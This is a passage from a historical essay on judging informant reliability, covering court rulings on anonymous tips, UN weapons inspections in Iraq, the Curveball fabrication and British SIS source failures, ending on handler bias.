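Canada's Supreme Court combined many of these ideas in *R. v. Debot* (1989). Justice Bertha Wilson asked whether the information was compelling, whether the source was credible, and whether police had corroborated the tip before the search. As in *Gates*, strength on one point can compensate for weakness on another. But Wilson added that police may need to verify more when they cannot assess the source's credibility, or when the tip has so few details that an innocent coincidence could explain a match. Police do not have to confirm every detail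 if events follow the predicted pattern closely enough to rule out coincidence. Her test keeps a checklist without requiring every item, which seems a sensible compromise between Rehnquist and Brennan.

Dutch courts convicted a man of bank robbery largely on statements from two anonymous people whom his lawyers could not question properly. In *Kostovski v. the Netherlands* (1989), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that police could use anonymous informants during an investigation but found that convicting him this way had made his trial unfair.

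In *Doorson v. the Netherlands* (1996), the European Court of Human Rights accepted a conviction for drug dealing that rested partly on two anonymous witnesses. A judge who knew their identities had questioned them with the defence lawyer present, and could check whether they had a grudge or a criminal record without revealing their names to the defendant. Since 2011 the Court has asked whether there was a good reason why the defence could not question a witness, how important the evidence was, and whether other safeguards made up for the disadvantage.

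### How often informants are wrong

Trial testimony gives some evidence of the damage false informants can do. *The Snitch System* (2004), a report by the Center on Wrongful Convictions at Northwestern University, examined 111 exonerations of people sentenced to death in American courts. Witnesses with an incentive to lie, such as prisoners hoping for shorter sentences, had helped to convict 51 of them, or 46 per cent. This figure doesn't measure how often informants lie, because it leaves out cases in which they told the truth. It does show that false testimony can go undetected at trial even though the defence can question the witness in front of a jury, and a judge reading an affidavit doesn't hear the witness questioned at all.

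The Supreme Court's cases make tips look more reliable than they are. Police found something illegal in every case, because someone whose search turns up nothing has no evidence to keep out of a trial and seldom goes to court. Published rulings therefore include very few false tips, and can't be used to work out how often anonymous accusers are right.

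## UN weapons inspectors and national intelligence tips in Iraq, 1991 to 2003

The UN inspectors who looked for banned weapons in Iraq had no agents and relied on tips from governments and defectors. Unlike published court rulings, their records include the searches that found nothing. For 2002 and 2003, these records and later testimony show roughly how many of the tips led to anything.

### Why the inspectors needed tips

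After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare and give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and its longer-range missiles. It created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to check the declarations on everything except nuclear weapons, which it left to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Hans Blix, who led the IAEA at the time, told the Iraq Inquiry (2010), Britain's official investigation of the 2003 war, that inspectors could go anywhere, ask to see anyone, question foreign suppliers and receive intelligence from governments. Until Iraq complied, no country was allowed to buy its oil.

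The Council expected Iraq to comply quickly. But Rolf Ekeus, the Swedish diplomat who chaired UNSCOM until 1997, estimated that Iraq had at first declared a quarter of its missile programme, about three-quarters of its chemical weapons, and none of its biological and nuclear weapons programmes (Yale-UN Oral History, *Rolf Ekeus*, 1998). The inspectors had to find the rest in a large country whose government was hiding it.

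UNSCOM kept small groups of experts in New York and borrowed other specialists for inspections that usually lasted a week or two. Six or seven countries supplied almost all its biological experts, and hardly anyone outside the nuclear powers knew how to recognise a warhead design. UNSCOM therefore depended on a few governments for staff as well as tips.

Ekeus wrote to governments in 1991 asking for whatever they knew. By his account, only the United States replied at first. Most of the early intelligence came as prepared summaries, often slanted to steer UNSCOM where the sender wanted. Governments shared more once they saw that UNSCOM could keep a secret. It refused to publish the names of Iraq's suppliers, even when the US Congress pressed for them, and discussed each company only with that company's government. The Washington Institute, an American think tank, credits this discretion with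 much of UNSCOM's success in tracing Iraq's purchases.

### From a tip to an inspection

In September 1991 UNSCOM recruited Scott Ritter, a former US Marine intelligence officer, to set up an Information Assessment Unit. According to Yale-UN Oral History's *Scott Ritter* (1998), the unit's first job was to receive information from governments, store it safely and analyse it for the people who planned inspections.

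Analysts compared each tip with what UNSCOM already had, including Iraq's declarations, photographs and earlier inspection reports. Ekeus thought UNSCOM eventually knew more about Iraq's weapons than any single intelligence service, because only UNSCOM could combine intelligence with its inspectors' own findings. A name that a defector mentioned in passing might be decisive for an analyst who knew where that person had worked, even if it meant nothing to another questioner. Other tips were hard to use because many defectors could not read maps. One might say only that a building was two hundred or perhaps a thousand metres past a turning.

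The unit then tried to fill the gaps. It could request a flight by an American U-2 spy plane, which photographed Iraq for UNSCOM from August 1991. A helicopter could take closer pictures. Analysts looked for signs such as a double fence around a remote building. If a site still seemed suspicious, the staff proposed an inspection and the chairman decided whether to approve it.

The team leader assembled the specialists in Bahrain and trained them without telling them the target. When the team drove out of Baghdad, Iraqi minders followed and tried to guess where it was going. If the team went south, the Iraqis could rule out sites to the north, and each fork in the road narrowed the list further. Whether the chief inspector was a chemist was another clue. A site could therefore get a few minutes' warning even if nobody had leaked the target.

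In this process, UNSCOM checked the claims of a government's source more than it assessed the source. It often could not question that person, but it could visit the place they had described.

### Two early successes

In 1991 an Iraqi defector told American officials that Iraq was enriching uranium with calutrons, huge electromagnetic machines that separate the kind of uranium a bomb needs. The United States had used calutrons in the Second World War and then largely abandoned them, so the report might easily have seemed improbable.

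That June, Iraqi guards stopped inspectors at the gate of a military site. Two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw trucks leaving from the back. The team drove round, caught up with the convoy and photographed its cargo before Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. Iraq's ambassador to the UN said the trucks carried agricultural equipment. Ekeus recalled that inspectors found the convoy again three or four weeks later, and that it carried calutrons.

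Other defectors told UNSCOM where in central Baghdad Iraq was hiding documents about its nuclear programme. Ekeus and Blix hesitated to send a team because they feared for its safety, but Ekeus approved a surprise inspection in September. The inspectors found a huge number of papers, including bomb designs and data on uranium enrichment. Iraqi officials seized some of the papers and held the team for several days. They later returned part of the seized papers.

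The inspectors could act on this tip without first settling the defectors' motives or reliability, because one visit would show whether the documents were there. Once the inspectors had read them, the case no longer depended on the defectors' word. A report that someone intends to build a weapon is much harder to test this way.

### The missing growth media

Iraq said it had no biological weapons programme and told inspectors that Al-Hakam, a remote plant, made chicken feed. The plant had watchtowers, a double fence and animal cages large enough for monkeys. Ekeus told Yale-UN Oral History that when UNSCOM asked for drawings of the building, the only part missing was the one showing the ventilation system. UNSCOM also learned that Iraq had bought costly filters that can trap microbes, which Iraqi officials said farmers needed because of the smell of cows.

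UNSCOM's decisive evidence came from Iraq's imports of growth media, the nutrients in which laboratories grow bacteria. The inspectors worked out from purchase records that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes in the late 1980s, while its hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year. At that rate the imports would have lasted almost two centuries, but growth media spoil within a few years. Iraq could not account for about 17 tonnes. UNSCOM reported this to the Security Council in April 1995, and on 1 July Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents, although it still denied putting them into weapons.

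Inspectors called this method a material balance. They added up what Iraq had bought or made, subtracted what it had used or destroyed, and asked about the difference. The method needed information from suppliers and governments but no source inside the Iraqi programme.

Looking for gaps in Iraq's accounts was less helpful by 2003. That February Blix, speaking for UNMOVIC, UNSCOM's successor, told the Security Council that a document suggested Iraq had not accounted for some 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent, but he warned against assuming that the agent existed. Iraq had destroyed many weapons in 1991 without inviting inspectors, and its records were worse than Blix had believed. In 1995 the missing tonnes of growth medium were evidence that Iraq had once had a biological weapons programme, because it had no innocent use for so much. By 2003 the past chemical programme was already well known,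 and a gap in the accounts could mean either hidden weapons or poor bookkeeping.

### What Hussein Kamel said

Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run Iraq's weapons programmes, defected to Jordan in August 1995, about five weeks after Iraq's admission. Iraq then led inspectors to a large collection of documents at his farm and blamed him for hiding them. The documents showed that Iraq had put biological agents into weapons and had started a crash programme in 1990 to build a nuclear bomb.

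UN officials questioned Kamel in Amman later that month. He told them that Iraq had destroyed its chemical and biological weapons on his orders but had kept some designs and production equipment. He was extremely well placed to know. He also hoped for foreign support against Saddam, which gave him a reason to make Iraq sound dangerous, so his statement that the weapons were gone deserved more weight than a claim that they remained. He might still have lied to protect weapons he hoped to control one day.

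American leaders later cited Kamel's defection without mentioning this part of his account. In August 2002 Vice-President Dick Cheney used it to argue that governments had often learned more from defectors than from inspections. In February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell told the Security Council that documents found after the defection had forced Iraq to admit making tonnes of the nerve agent VX. Ekeus said the inspectors who dug a safe out of a collapsed bunker had proved this. The UN's record of the Amman interview became public later in February, less than a month before the invasion.

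Blix said in Arms Control Today's *Interview with Hans Blix* that Kamel's papers were valuable as history and proved that Iraq had lied, but did not lead anyone to a hidden weapon.

### The spying affair and the end of UNSCOM

UNSCOM's dependence on governments also gave their intelligence services a way into Iraq. The United States, Britain, Canada and Australia ran a facility in Bahrain called Gateway, where they briefed inspectors before a mission and debriefed them afterwards. Every inspector signed a promise to report only to UNSCOM's chairman unless the chairman agreed otherwise. In February 1998 Ekeus played down the danger, saying that spies tended to stand out among real scientists. In October 1998 Ritter told Yale-UN Oral History that every inspector supplied by a government also reported privately to that government.

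Ritter had left the UN payroll, and from 1995 the US Defense Department paid him. That year he began working with Israeli photo interpreters on U-2 film, an arrangement that Ekeus had feared would destroy UNSCOM if it became public. Ritter also led inspections meant to provoke Iraq's security services so that UNSCOM could record their reactions. These inspections could reveal how Iraq hid things, but they also gathered information about the people who protected Saddam that would help any government that wanted to bomb or overthrow him.

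Iraq repeatedly blocked inspections in 1998. In December UNSCOM withdrew its staff just before American and British air strikes, and Iraq did not let them return. In January 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UNSCOM's operations to eavesdrop on Iraq. Blix told the Iraq Inquiry that the scandal discredited the whole organisation. Iraq had obstructed inspectors since 1991, long before the eavesdropping began, so the eavesdropping was not the only reason inspections ended. But it made Iraq's accusations of spying partly true, and it was one reason the Security Council replaced UNSCOM in December 1999.

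### What the intelligence services feared

The services had good reasons to limit what they shared with the inspectors. Iraq eavesdropped on the inspectors so persistently that UNSCOM built soundproof rooms in its Baghdad office. Ritter said that American and British reports showed France and Russia passing information to Iraq, and that Russian officials in Baghdad questioned Russian inspectors and then briefed Iraq's deputy prime minister. He relied for this evidence on two governments that were rivals of the countries he accused, though he praised individual Russian colleagues. An inspection could also expose a source if only a few people knew what was at the site.

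But the precautions sometimes kept useful information from the inspectors. Israel gave the United States intelligence that it hoped would reach UNSCOM. American rules did not allow officials to pass it on unless they could confirm it from their own sources, so it piled up in Washington, according to Ritter. The United States also barred inspectors from taking U-2 photographs into Iraq. Some chief inspectors broke this rule because they couldn't find their way with hand-drawn maps.

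Secrecy also hurt UNSCOM politically. When Iraq called an inspection a provocation, UNSCOM could not tell the Security Council exactly what it was looking for, because it did not trust some of the Council's members. So it had to ask governments to support intrusive searches largely on trust.

UNSCOM received a report that Iraq was hiding three nuclear weapons, complete except for their fissile cores. According to the Washington Institute, the report named the officers involved, the type of truck they used and the hiding places. Iraq did not let UNSCOM check. American-led teams searched the country after the 2003 invasion and found no such weapons. The report was almost certainly false despite its detail, which courts have sometimes treated as a sign that an informant has inside knowledge.

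### One-way traffic

The new body, the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), had to employ its inspectors as UN staff. Blix, who became its head in March 2000, moved the transit base from Bahrain to Cyprus and stopped using Gateway. Governments could give tips to UNMOVIC but would get no intelligence in return, a rule he called "one-way traffic" in the IAEA Bulletin (2004). The Washington Institute reported that only Blix and one intelligence officer, a general from New Zealand, received the tips directly.

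Blix applied the rule flexibly. He thought UNMOVIC had probably told the services that sent tips whether it had found anything. That seems sensible, because a service can't learn which of its sources are reliable if it never hears the results. A report on one site also reveals far less than a full debriefing of everyone who went there.

UNMOVIC's independence left it with less experienced inspectors. In a passage the Iraq Inquiry published, British defence intelligence noted that few of the inspectors had worked in Iraq and that their contracts were short.

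### A hundred tips and three finds

Inspectors returned to Iraq on 27 November 2002 and left on 18 March 2003, two days before the invasion. UNMOVIC made 731 inspections at 411 sites and the IAEA made 237 at 148 sites, according to Arms Control Today's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003*.

Blix told the Iraq Inquiry that UNMOVIC had received about 100 suggestions of places to visit and had time for about 30, including a site that Curveball had described. None of the 30 contained a weapon of mass destruction. In 2003 and 2004 he said that intelligence had led inspectors to illegally imported rocket engines at one site, nuclear documents in a scientist's home, and empty chemical warheads at a third site. By 2010 he recalled that inspectors had found the warheads on their own, at a site Iraq had declared. The tips therefore led to two or three finds in about 30 visits, or at best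 one in ten.

British intelligence had supplied the tips about the engines and the documents. The Iraq Inquiry records that in February 2003 an official in the Secret Intelligence Service (SIS) told Downing Street that its strike rate was low but that it was responsible for two of UNMOVIC's three finds. SIS had a point, because the more than 900 other visits produced only a handful of finds, such as a small bottle of a chemical used to make mustard gas. But many of those visits were for routine monitoring or to get to know a site, so the comparison overstates the tips' advantage. Blix also objected to counting such "hits" at all, because the governments had said they were looking for weapons.

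Records differ on how many of the sites suggested by Britain the inspectors visited. British defence intelligence wrote that by early February the inspectors had visited or inspected all but one of the recommended sites. According to the Iraq Inquiry, Lord Butler's review heard that Britain had suggested 19 sites, of which UNMOVIC visited seven, partly examined one and surveyed another with ground-penetrating radar.

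The 30 visits that found no weapons should have weakened confidence in the intelligence. Suppose an official was 90 per cent sure that Iraq had hidden weapons, and thought each visit had a one in ten chance of finding some if they existed. The chance of all 30 visits finding nothing would be about 4 per cent if Iraq had weapons, and 100 per cent if it had none. The official's confidence should therefore drop from 90 to about 28 per cent. If each visit had only a one in twenty chance, it should still drop to about 66 per cent.

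This calculation assumes the visits succeed or fail independently. If Iraq could always move the weapons in time, 30 failures would be little more informative than one. British defence intelligence believed something close to this, reporting that Iraq kept banned material in one place for no more than 24 hours, according to the Iraq Inquiry's *Iraq WMD assessments, October 2002 to March 2003*. Blix answered in Arms Control Today that a few hours' notice was enough to hide documents or small containers, but not to dismantle a missile programme or move large stocks of chemical weapons. He also did not think Iraq had penetrated UNMOVIC.

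SIS drew a different conclusion from the failures. In its February message, it said that inspectors had often found something else hidden even where there were no weapons, and that the inspections had exposed Iraq's "game". According to the Iraq Inquiry, SIS told Downing Street on 20 February that it had asked its best-placed sources to do everything possible to help produce a major find within two weeks. Sources who receive such a request know what their handlers want to hear, which makes a positive report less convincing.

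Blix had also expected to find weapons, and in December 2002 he still thought Iraq probably had them. He told Tony Blair, the British prime minister, much the same on 20 February 2003, but added that there might not be many and that it would be absurd to invade with 250,000 men and find very little. According to the BBC's *Hans Blix*, he said years later that the inspections should have led the British and American governments to conclude that their sources were poor.

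### The inspectors' reputation after the war

Lord Butler concluded in 2004 that UNSCOM and the IAEA appeared to have been "more effective than was realised at the time" in dismantling Iraq's banned programmes. The UK government quoted this judgement in its 2005 response, *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction*, and said it recognised the agencies' valuable role.

The inspectors had not fully realised how far Iraq had been disarmed either. Ekeus later told UNA-UK, a British charity that supports the UN, that by 1998 "we were certain" that Iraq's banned weapons capabilities were gone. But in his February 1998 interview he was still worried about nuclear warhead designs, missing VX and 80 missile engines that Iraq had built in secret. UNSCOM had helped to disarm Iraq but could not prove that disarmament was complete, partly because Iraq had destroyed so much in secret.

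Butler also found that much of what governments reliably knew about Iraq's weapons in the mid- and late 1990s came from UNSCOM and IAEA reports. When the inspectors left in 1998, the intelligence services lost one of their best sources and their main way of checking the others. Ekeus thought that governments' information after that was meagre and rested more on guesswork.

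## Curveball and the British "source on trial", 2000 to 2004

Curveball flew into Munich in November 1999, less than a year after the UN inspectors left Iraq. His real name was Rafed al Janabi, according to BBC News' *Chilcot report* (2016). He was a chemical engineer in his late twenties, and at first he asked for asylum because he had embezzled government money and faced prison at home. He later told German intelligence officers at a refugee centre near Nuremberg that he had led a team that equipped trucks to brew biological weapons.

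The Germans assigned him two case officers and a team of scientists, who questioned him from January 2000 to September 2001. Drogin and Goetz report that he helped his questioners build a scale model of Djerf al-Nadaf, a group of warehouses south-east of Baghdad where he said he had helped to assemble one of the units in 1997. He said trucks could enter or leave the building at either end. He named other sites, but knew of them only second-hand.

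UN inspectors had suspected since 1992 that Iraq might be making germ weapons in vehicles. In 1994, acting on an Israeli tip, they stopped ice-cream trucks in Baghdad but found nothing suspicious. Curveball's story, like al-Haideri's, therefore fitted existing suspicions. The gaps in his knowledge also made him more believable. A German analyst said it would have been easier to assume he was lying if he had claimed expertise in biological weapons.

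### A source nobody checked

The German service would not let Americans question Curveball, saying that he hated them and spoke no English. It interviewed him in a mixture of Arabic, English and German, and wrote summaries in German. A team from the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) in Munich translated these into English and summarised them again. The DIA then sent almost 100 reports to other American agencies.

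The DIA did nothing to check Curveball himself. One of its officials told the WMD Commission that its human-intelligence service was just a "conduit". The service believed that validating a source was entirely the analysts' job, and that a source was validated if they found his information credible. When the CIA wrote in February 2003 that nobody had vetted Curveball, a DIA division chief was "shocked" at the suggestion that Curveball might be unreliable. A colleague replied that the CIA was "up to their old tricks".

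The Commission called this a major failure. An analyst can judge whether a story is consistent, is technically possible and fits the access the source claims. But someone in the field has to confirm that the source had that access, look into motives and rule out hostile control. This is harder when a foreign service handles the source, though CIA operations officers routinely attempt it. The analysts had judged only the number in the letter-and-number grade, but the DIA treated their judgment as if it also settled the letter.

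American assessments became more confident over the next two years. In December 2000 an intelligence report said that "credible reporting from a single source suggests" Iraq had made biological agents, and added that the agencies could not confirm it. By October 2001 CIA analysts were writing that Iraq "continues to produce" at least three agents. The national estimate of October 2002 said that Iraq had biological weapons. Curveball's account had not changed, according to Drogin and Goetz. Analysts had estimated the maximum output of seven mobile units, although he claimed to have seen only one.

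### The warnings and what became of them

The WMD Commission and Drogin and Goetz describe a series of warnings before the war.

| Date | Warning | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| May 2000 | A doctor working for the CIA met Curveball and found him badly hungover and fluent in English | The doctor told colleagues informally; supervisors received the concerns by e-mail on 4 February 2003 |
| Early 2001 | The German service called him "out of control" and could not find him | CIA weapons analysts knew, but analysts at other agencies did not |
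| 2001 | Two foreign services noticed a wall across the route he had described | CIA analysts set it aside |
| April 2002 | British intelligence said some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators | The same message said that much of his reporting was probably true, and analysts stayed confident |
| Autumn 2002 | A German official privately told a senior CIA officer that he might be a fabricator | The officer passed it on, but did not know how much depended on Curveball |
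| December 2002 | CIA operations officers argued against relying on him | The analysts won the argument |
| 27 January 2003 | The CIA's station in Germany warned that nobody could verify his information | The US Secretary of State, Colin Powell, used it at the UN on 5 February |

Several of these warnings were evidence that Curveball was unstable more than that his story was false. The doctor had gone to take blood, to see whether Curveball had been exposed to germs in an accident he had described, and the results were inconclusive. Curveball's hangover was little evidence about his honesty. His good English mattered more, but mainly because it showed that the German service had given a false reason for keeping Americans away.

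The wall was much stronger evidence because it contradicted the story itself. CIA analysts suggested that Iraq might have put up a temporary structure to fool satellites. Suppose an analyst was 80 per cent sure of Curveball's account. Suppose images would show a wall across the route half the time if he had invented the story, but only one time in twenty if he was telling the truth. Seeing the wall should then lower the analyst's confidence to 29 per cent. Even if Iraq was so deceptive that images would show such a wall one time in four when he was telling the truth, the analyst's confidence should fall to 67 per cent.

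Because analysts assumed Iraqi deception, they could also treat failed searches as evidence that the mobile units existed. A CIA memorandum said that UNSCOM's "years of fruitless searches" showed the units were well hidden. The analysts seem never to have considered that the units might not exist.

### The argument inside the CIA

In the autumn of 2002 Tyler Drumheller, who ran the CIA's spying in Europe, asked a German intelligence official over lunch for access to Curveball. Drumheller recalled the official saying that Curveball was "crazy" and probably a fabricator, and that the German service would deny this in public to avoid embarrassment.

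On 19 December an aide to John McLaughlin, the CIA's deputy director, called a meeting to settle how the agency should judge Curveball. One of Drumheller's officers argued that nobody had vetted Curveball, that his reporting had improved suspiciously over time, and that he had become less helpful once he had permission to stay in Germany. The CIA's leading analyst on the case answered that his information was detailed, technically accurate and supported by another source. The officer replied that the supporting evidence showed only that Curveball had been to the site, and that he might have found the rest in public material. At one meeting, according to Drogin and Goetz, the analyst said she had confirmed many of Curveball's details on the internet, and the officer exclaimed that Curveball had got them there too.

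The analyst was defending the plausibility of the trucks, while the officer was questioning Curveball's credibility. McLaughlin's aide relied on the analyst as the "master of the case". In his summary, the aide wrote that American agencies had judged Curveball credible after "an exhaustive review", and mentioned only later that the German service might be lowering its opinion of him. According to the officer, the CIA's head of operations, James Pavitt, then told her that such judgements belonged to analysts. Pavitt did not remember the meeting but said he would have agreed with that view. The CIA's spying branch had thus taken much the same position as the DIA.

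On 20 December the Germans refused access again, but allowed the United States to use the information publicly. Drumheller said he warned McLaughlin before Powell's speech and raised the problem with the CIA's director, George Tenet, the night before it. McLaughlin and Tenet denied these conversations took place. The Commission could not fully settle the dispute, but found that the criticism became less pointed when officers put it in writing and as it moved up the agency. It found no evidence that anyone told Powell about the criticism.

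### Three sources that seemed to agree

The October 2002 estimate attributed its judgement on mobile facilities to multiple sources, but Curveball had supplied about 100 reports and three other people had supplied one each.

One was another asylum seeker, who told the DIA in June 2001 that Iraq had transportable facilities. He retracted this claim in October 2003. CIA analysts asked the DIA to find out why but got no further information. By March 2005 the DIA had still not recalled or corrected his report.

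Another was the man whom the Senate committee later called Source Two. The Iraqi National Congress had brought him to the DIA, which first questioned him in February 2002. He reported that Iraq had decided in 1996 to build mobile laboratories to evade inspectors. The CIA and a foreign service soon judged him a fabricator, and in May 2002 the DIA issued a fabrication notice on their recommendation, but it did not recall his report. According to the Commission, the report came back into use because the DIA had not attached the notice to it in the database. Analysts therefore had to remember the notice and recognise which reports came from him, which the text did not always reveal. A DIA official who knew about the notice attended two meetings on Powell's speech in February 2003 but did not realise that the speech used this source. The DIA later began attaching such notices to the reports themselves.

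The third person reported fermenters on trucks and railway cars. Drogin and Goetz say that all three supporting sources were frauds and that two had ties to Chalabi. The Commission, which had the classified files, calls the three only "problematic". It says that sources from Chalabi's exile group had a "negligible" effect on the overall assessments, and it found no evidence that the group had directed Curveball.

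People who doubted Curveball were reassured by evidence they thought somebody else had. The German officials said their American colleagues had often assured them that three or four sources supported him. When the German supervisor watched Powell's speech, he assumed the Americans must have plenty of evidence from satellites and special forces. Drumheller also assumed there was other reporting, and could not imagine that Curveball was "it".

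### What "credible" meant

The October estimate described Curveball as a defector whom the intelligence agencies "deemed credible". According to the WMD Commission, this apparently meant only that his reporting was technically plausible. American contractors had reproduced his design and found that it worked. This was weak evidence that the trucks existed, because a trained chemical engineer could describe a workable system that Iraq had never built. An ordinary reader would have taken "credible" to mean that the agencies trusted him, and the estimate did not mention that they had never had direct access to him or that he was difficult to handle. Later rules on the wording of reports tried to prevent this kind of misunderstanding.

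Accounts also differ on whether Curveball claimed to be an eyewitness. Powell told the UN that an eyewitness had been at the site when an accident killed 12 technicians. German officials told Drogin and Goetz that Curveball had only heard rumours of an accident, while the WMD Commission writes that he claimed to have been there. His statements were translated repeatedly, so it is hard to know which he said, but travel records later showed that he was not in Iraq at the time. The Iraq Inquiry records that by September 2004 Britain's SIS was no longer sure he had ever told the Germans he believed the trucks were for biological weapons.

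### The visit, the recall and the admission

UN inspectors went to Djerf al-Nadaf on 8 February 2003, three days after Powell's speech. The doors were locked, so Rocco Casagrande, a microbiologist, crawled in through a flap in the wall. He took samples from the floor, the walls and a discarded shower basin, and found no trace of germs. This was only modest evidence against Curveball's account, because more than four years had passed since the supposed accident. But the building had no doors where the trucks supposedly entered, and a solid wall six feet high surrounded most of it. The inspection took three and a half hours and answered a question that had been open since 2001. On 7 March, two weeks before the invasion began, Blix told the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence of mobile biological facilities.

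American investigators in Iraq then found Curveball's personnel file. His employer had dismissed him in 1995, the year he said the secret project began. He had finished last in his engineering class, not first. By the end of October 2003, CIA analysts in Iraq reported that his story was "all false", but the agency's managers still did not withdraw it. According to the CIA's inspector general, the managers wanted the weapons search to finish and were still trying to get access to Curveball, and their analysts disagreed with each other. Analysts also told the Commission that managers worried about how withdrawing the story would look to the agency's leaders and the White House.

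In March 2004 the Germans finally let a CIA officer question Curveball. The officer showed him satellite images and asked about the contradictions. He mumbled, suggested that a photograph was doctored and eventually stopped talking. The CIA recalled his reports in May, after spending more than a month tracking them all down.

In 2013 a BBC interviewer told Curveball that the war had rested on a lie he had told, and he answered "yes". A fabricator's confession is weak evidence by itself, but the personnel file and travel records support this one. It is unclear how much he invented. Iraqi records show that in 1995 officials at his workplace considered putting seed-handling machinery on trucks, so he may have built his story around something he had heard.

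### A source "on trial"

On 11 September 2002, two weeks before the British government published its dossier, SIS issued a report from "a new source on trial with direct access". The report said that Iraq had accelerated production of chemical and biological agents and built more facilities. According to BBC News, SIS's chief, Sir Richard Dearlove, mentioned the source's "phenomenal access" to John Scarlett, who chaired the committee that agrees Britain's intelligence assessments. Dearlove briefed Tony Blair the next day but warned that the source was unproven.

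SIS was dealing with an intermediary and had never met the man who reportedly worked in the weapons programme. The Iraq Inquiry found that the report did not make this clear.

On 23 September a second report from the same chain said that Iraq had loaded nerve agents into containers that included "linked hollow glass spheres". In early October somebody pointed out to SIS that chemical munitions did not normally use glass, and that the film *The Rock* had wrongly shown nerve agent in glass beads. SIS had noticed the resemblance but knew of some precedents for glass containers. It decided to pursue the matter when the source delivered the further material he had promised, but the material never came. By 9 December SIS officers suspected that the source had "made up all or part" of his dealings with the sub-source. By mid-February 2003 they knew he had been lying for some time, but SIS did not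 tell Downing Street.

To protect the source, SIS had shown the first report to only a few senior people. Chemical and biological specialists in the Defence Intelligence Staff, who thought the draft dossier overstated the evidence of current production, did not see it. If they had, they could have asked how the source knew what he claimed. The detail about glass spheres came too late to help them, because it was in the second report and the government published the dossier the next day.

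SIS later said the dossier had not drawn on the report, and BBC News says the dossier contained no information from this source. But the Iraq Inquiry found that the report had given the drafters the confidence to write that Iraq had "continued to produce" chemical and biological agents. Both accounts can be true, because a secret report can make drafters more confident without supplying any of their facts. That kind of influence is very hard to find and undo.

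On 3 April 2003, with the war under way, SIS combined the two reports and sent them to a wider group of readers. The new version mentioned *The Rock* but said there was no reason to dismiss most of the material. By then SIS had known for more than six weeks that its source was a liar. In June its officers finally met the sub-source, who denied supplying any of the information.

SIS withdrew the reports on 29 July. It wrote in its notice that this did "not necessarily invalidate their contents". That is logically correct, because an invented report is not evidence either way. But readers then need to return to what they believed before they saw the report, which they can do only if they know it was withdrawn. SIS sent the notice to the offices of the foreign and defence secretaries but not to Downing Street. One SIS officer told the Inquiry that such notices were not something ministers "get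 up early to read". On 30 July Dearlove wrote to Blair that he was confident the pre-war intelligence would "be proved correct". Blair learned of the withdrawal through the Butler review in 2004.

### Sources behind the sources

The claim that Iraq could use some weapons within 45 minutes also reached SIS indirectly, through an established source who had passed it on from a sub-source. SIS did not meet the sub-source until 2004, and the meeting cast doubt on his reporting. SIS called this a "snag", which the foreign secretary, Jack Straw, thought "a very major understatement". When SIS withdrew the line of reporting that September, it was concerned that the source might have coached or misreported the sub-source, or that the sub-source might have invented the reports. Symons (2004), a Foreign Office minister, told Parliament in October that SIS had formally withdrawn both this line and Curveball's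 reporting.

Another important British source reported accurately on some subjects, but on stocks of chemical and biological weapons he could only repeat what he heard from his high-level contacts in Baghdad. He and the source behind the 45-minute claim produced about two-thirds of the reports that SIS circulated in 2002. Their good records on other subjects made it easier to believe what they passed on about weapons.

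This hearsay could be sincere but wrong. One SIS officer told the Inquiry that many Iraqis in contact with foreigners believed their country had the weapons. Butler found that post-war checks supported two other SIS sources, whose reports on Iraq's chemical and biological weapons had been less worrying than the rest.

### Did political pressure matter more?

Some of those involved thought political pressure had damaged the checking. An SIS officer told the Iraq Inquiry that the service was under "quite extraordinary pressure" and had "marketed" the September reports before fully validating them. The same officer denied that SIS faced unusual pressure in January 2003, when Blair told Dearlove, perhaps half in jest, that his fate was in Dearlove's hands. In Washington, when the CIA doctor raised concerns about Curveball, the doctor's supervisor wrote back that the war was "going to happen regardless"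 of what Curveball had said.

The timing counts against pressure as the main cause in Curveball's case. The DIA began passing on his reports in early 2000 without vetting him, and senior policymakers had his information that spring, before George W. Bush became president. The WMD Commission found no sign that the agencies had distorted the evidence, and put most of the blame on analysts' assumptions about Iraq. But its mandate did not cover how policymakers used the intelligence.

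Pressure seems to explain more of what happened later. American assessments became much firmer after September 2001 without anything new from Curveball, and the Iraq Inquiry found that the British government's urgency and certainty had fuelled the demand for its dossier. Pressure can also weaken the checks on sources. Another SIS officer told the Inquiry that when senior people intervene in a case, they cut out expertise and may silence challenge. SIS's own checking sections had lost influence by then. Better methods would probably have kept these reports out of the case for war, but they might not have prevented the war, since the case didn't rest on Curveball alone.

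### What failed in each case

The DIA had access to the Iraqi National Congress source, and the CIA and a foreign service soon caught his fabrication. But the agencies failed to recall his false report, so it stayed in circulation. They also wrongly counted it, along with two other thin reports, as corroboration for Curveball.

In both British chains, the first failure was one of access. SIS relied for months or longer on sub-sources it had never met, and in the "on trial" case the wording hid this from readers. SIS then failed to recall those reports properly. It reissued them after it knew that the source had lied, and it did not send the withdrawal notice to the prime minister.

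The first problem in Curveball's case was that American intelligence lacked direct access to him, which describing him as "credible" obscured. According to Drumheller, the CIA officer who questioned him in 2004 concluded within about a week that he was lying. The Commission thought that American intelligence leaders should have pushed harder for that interview before the war, even if doing so significantly harmed relations with the German service.

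## Validation units and handler bias, from the 1970s to the 2020s

Both the DIA and the CIA's spying branch left it to analysts to decide whether to trust Curveball. Handlers could make such decisions instead, since they know their sources best, but they also have the most to lose if a source turns out to be bad.

Handler bias is a handler's tendency to judge a source more kindly than the evidence warrants because of career interests, past effort and loyalty. A handler may spend years on one source, and the recruitment and each report that readers value help the handler's career. If the source proves to be a fabricator, the handler loses that credit and has to explain the money and effort spent on the case. The handler may also feel loyal because the source may be risking prison on the handler's word. The bias need not involve dishonesty. A handler who knows a source well can often explain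 something that would worry a stranger, and sometimes the explanation is right.

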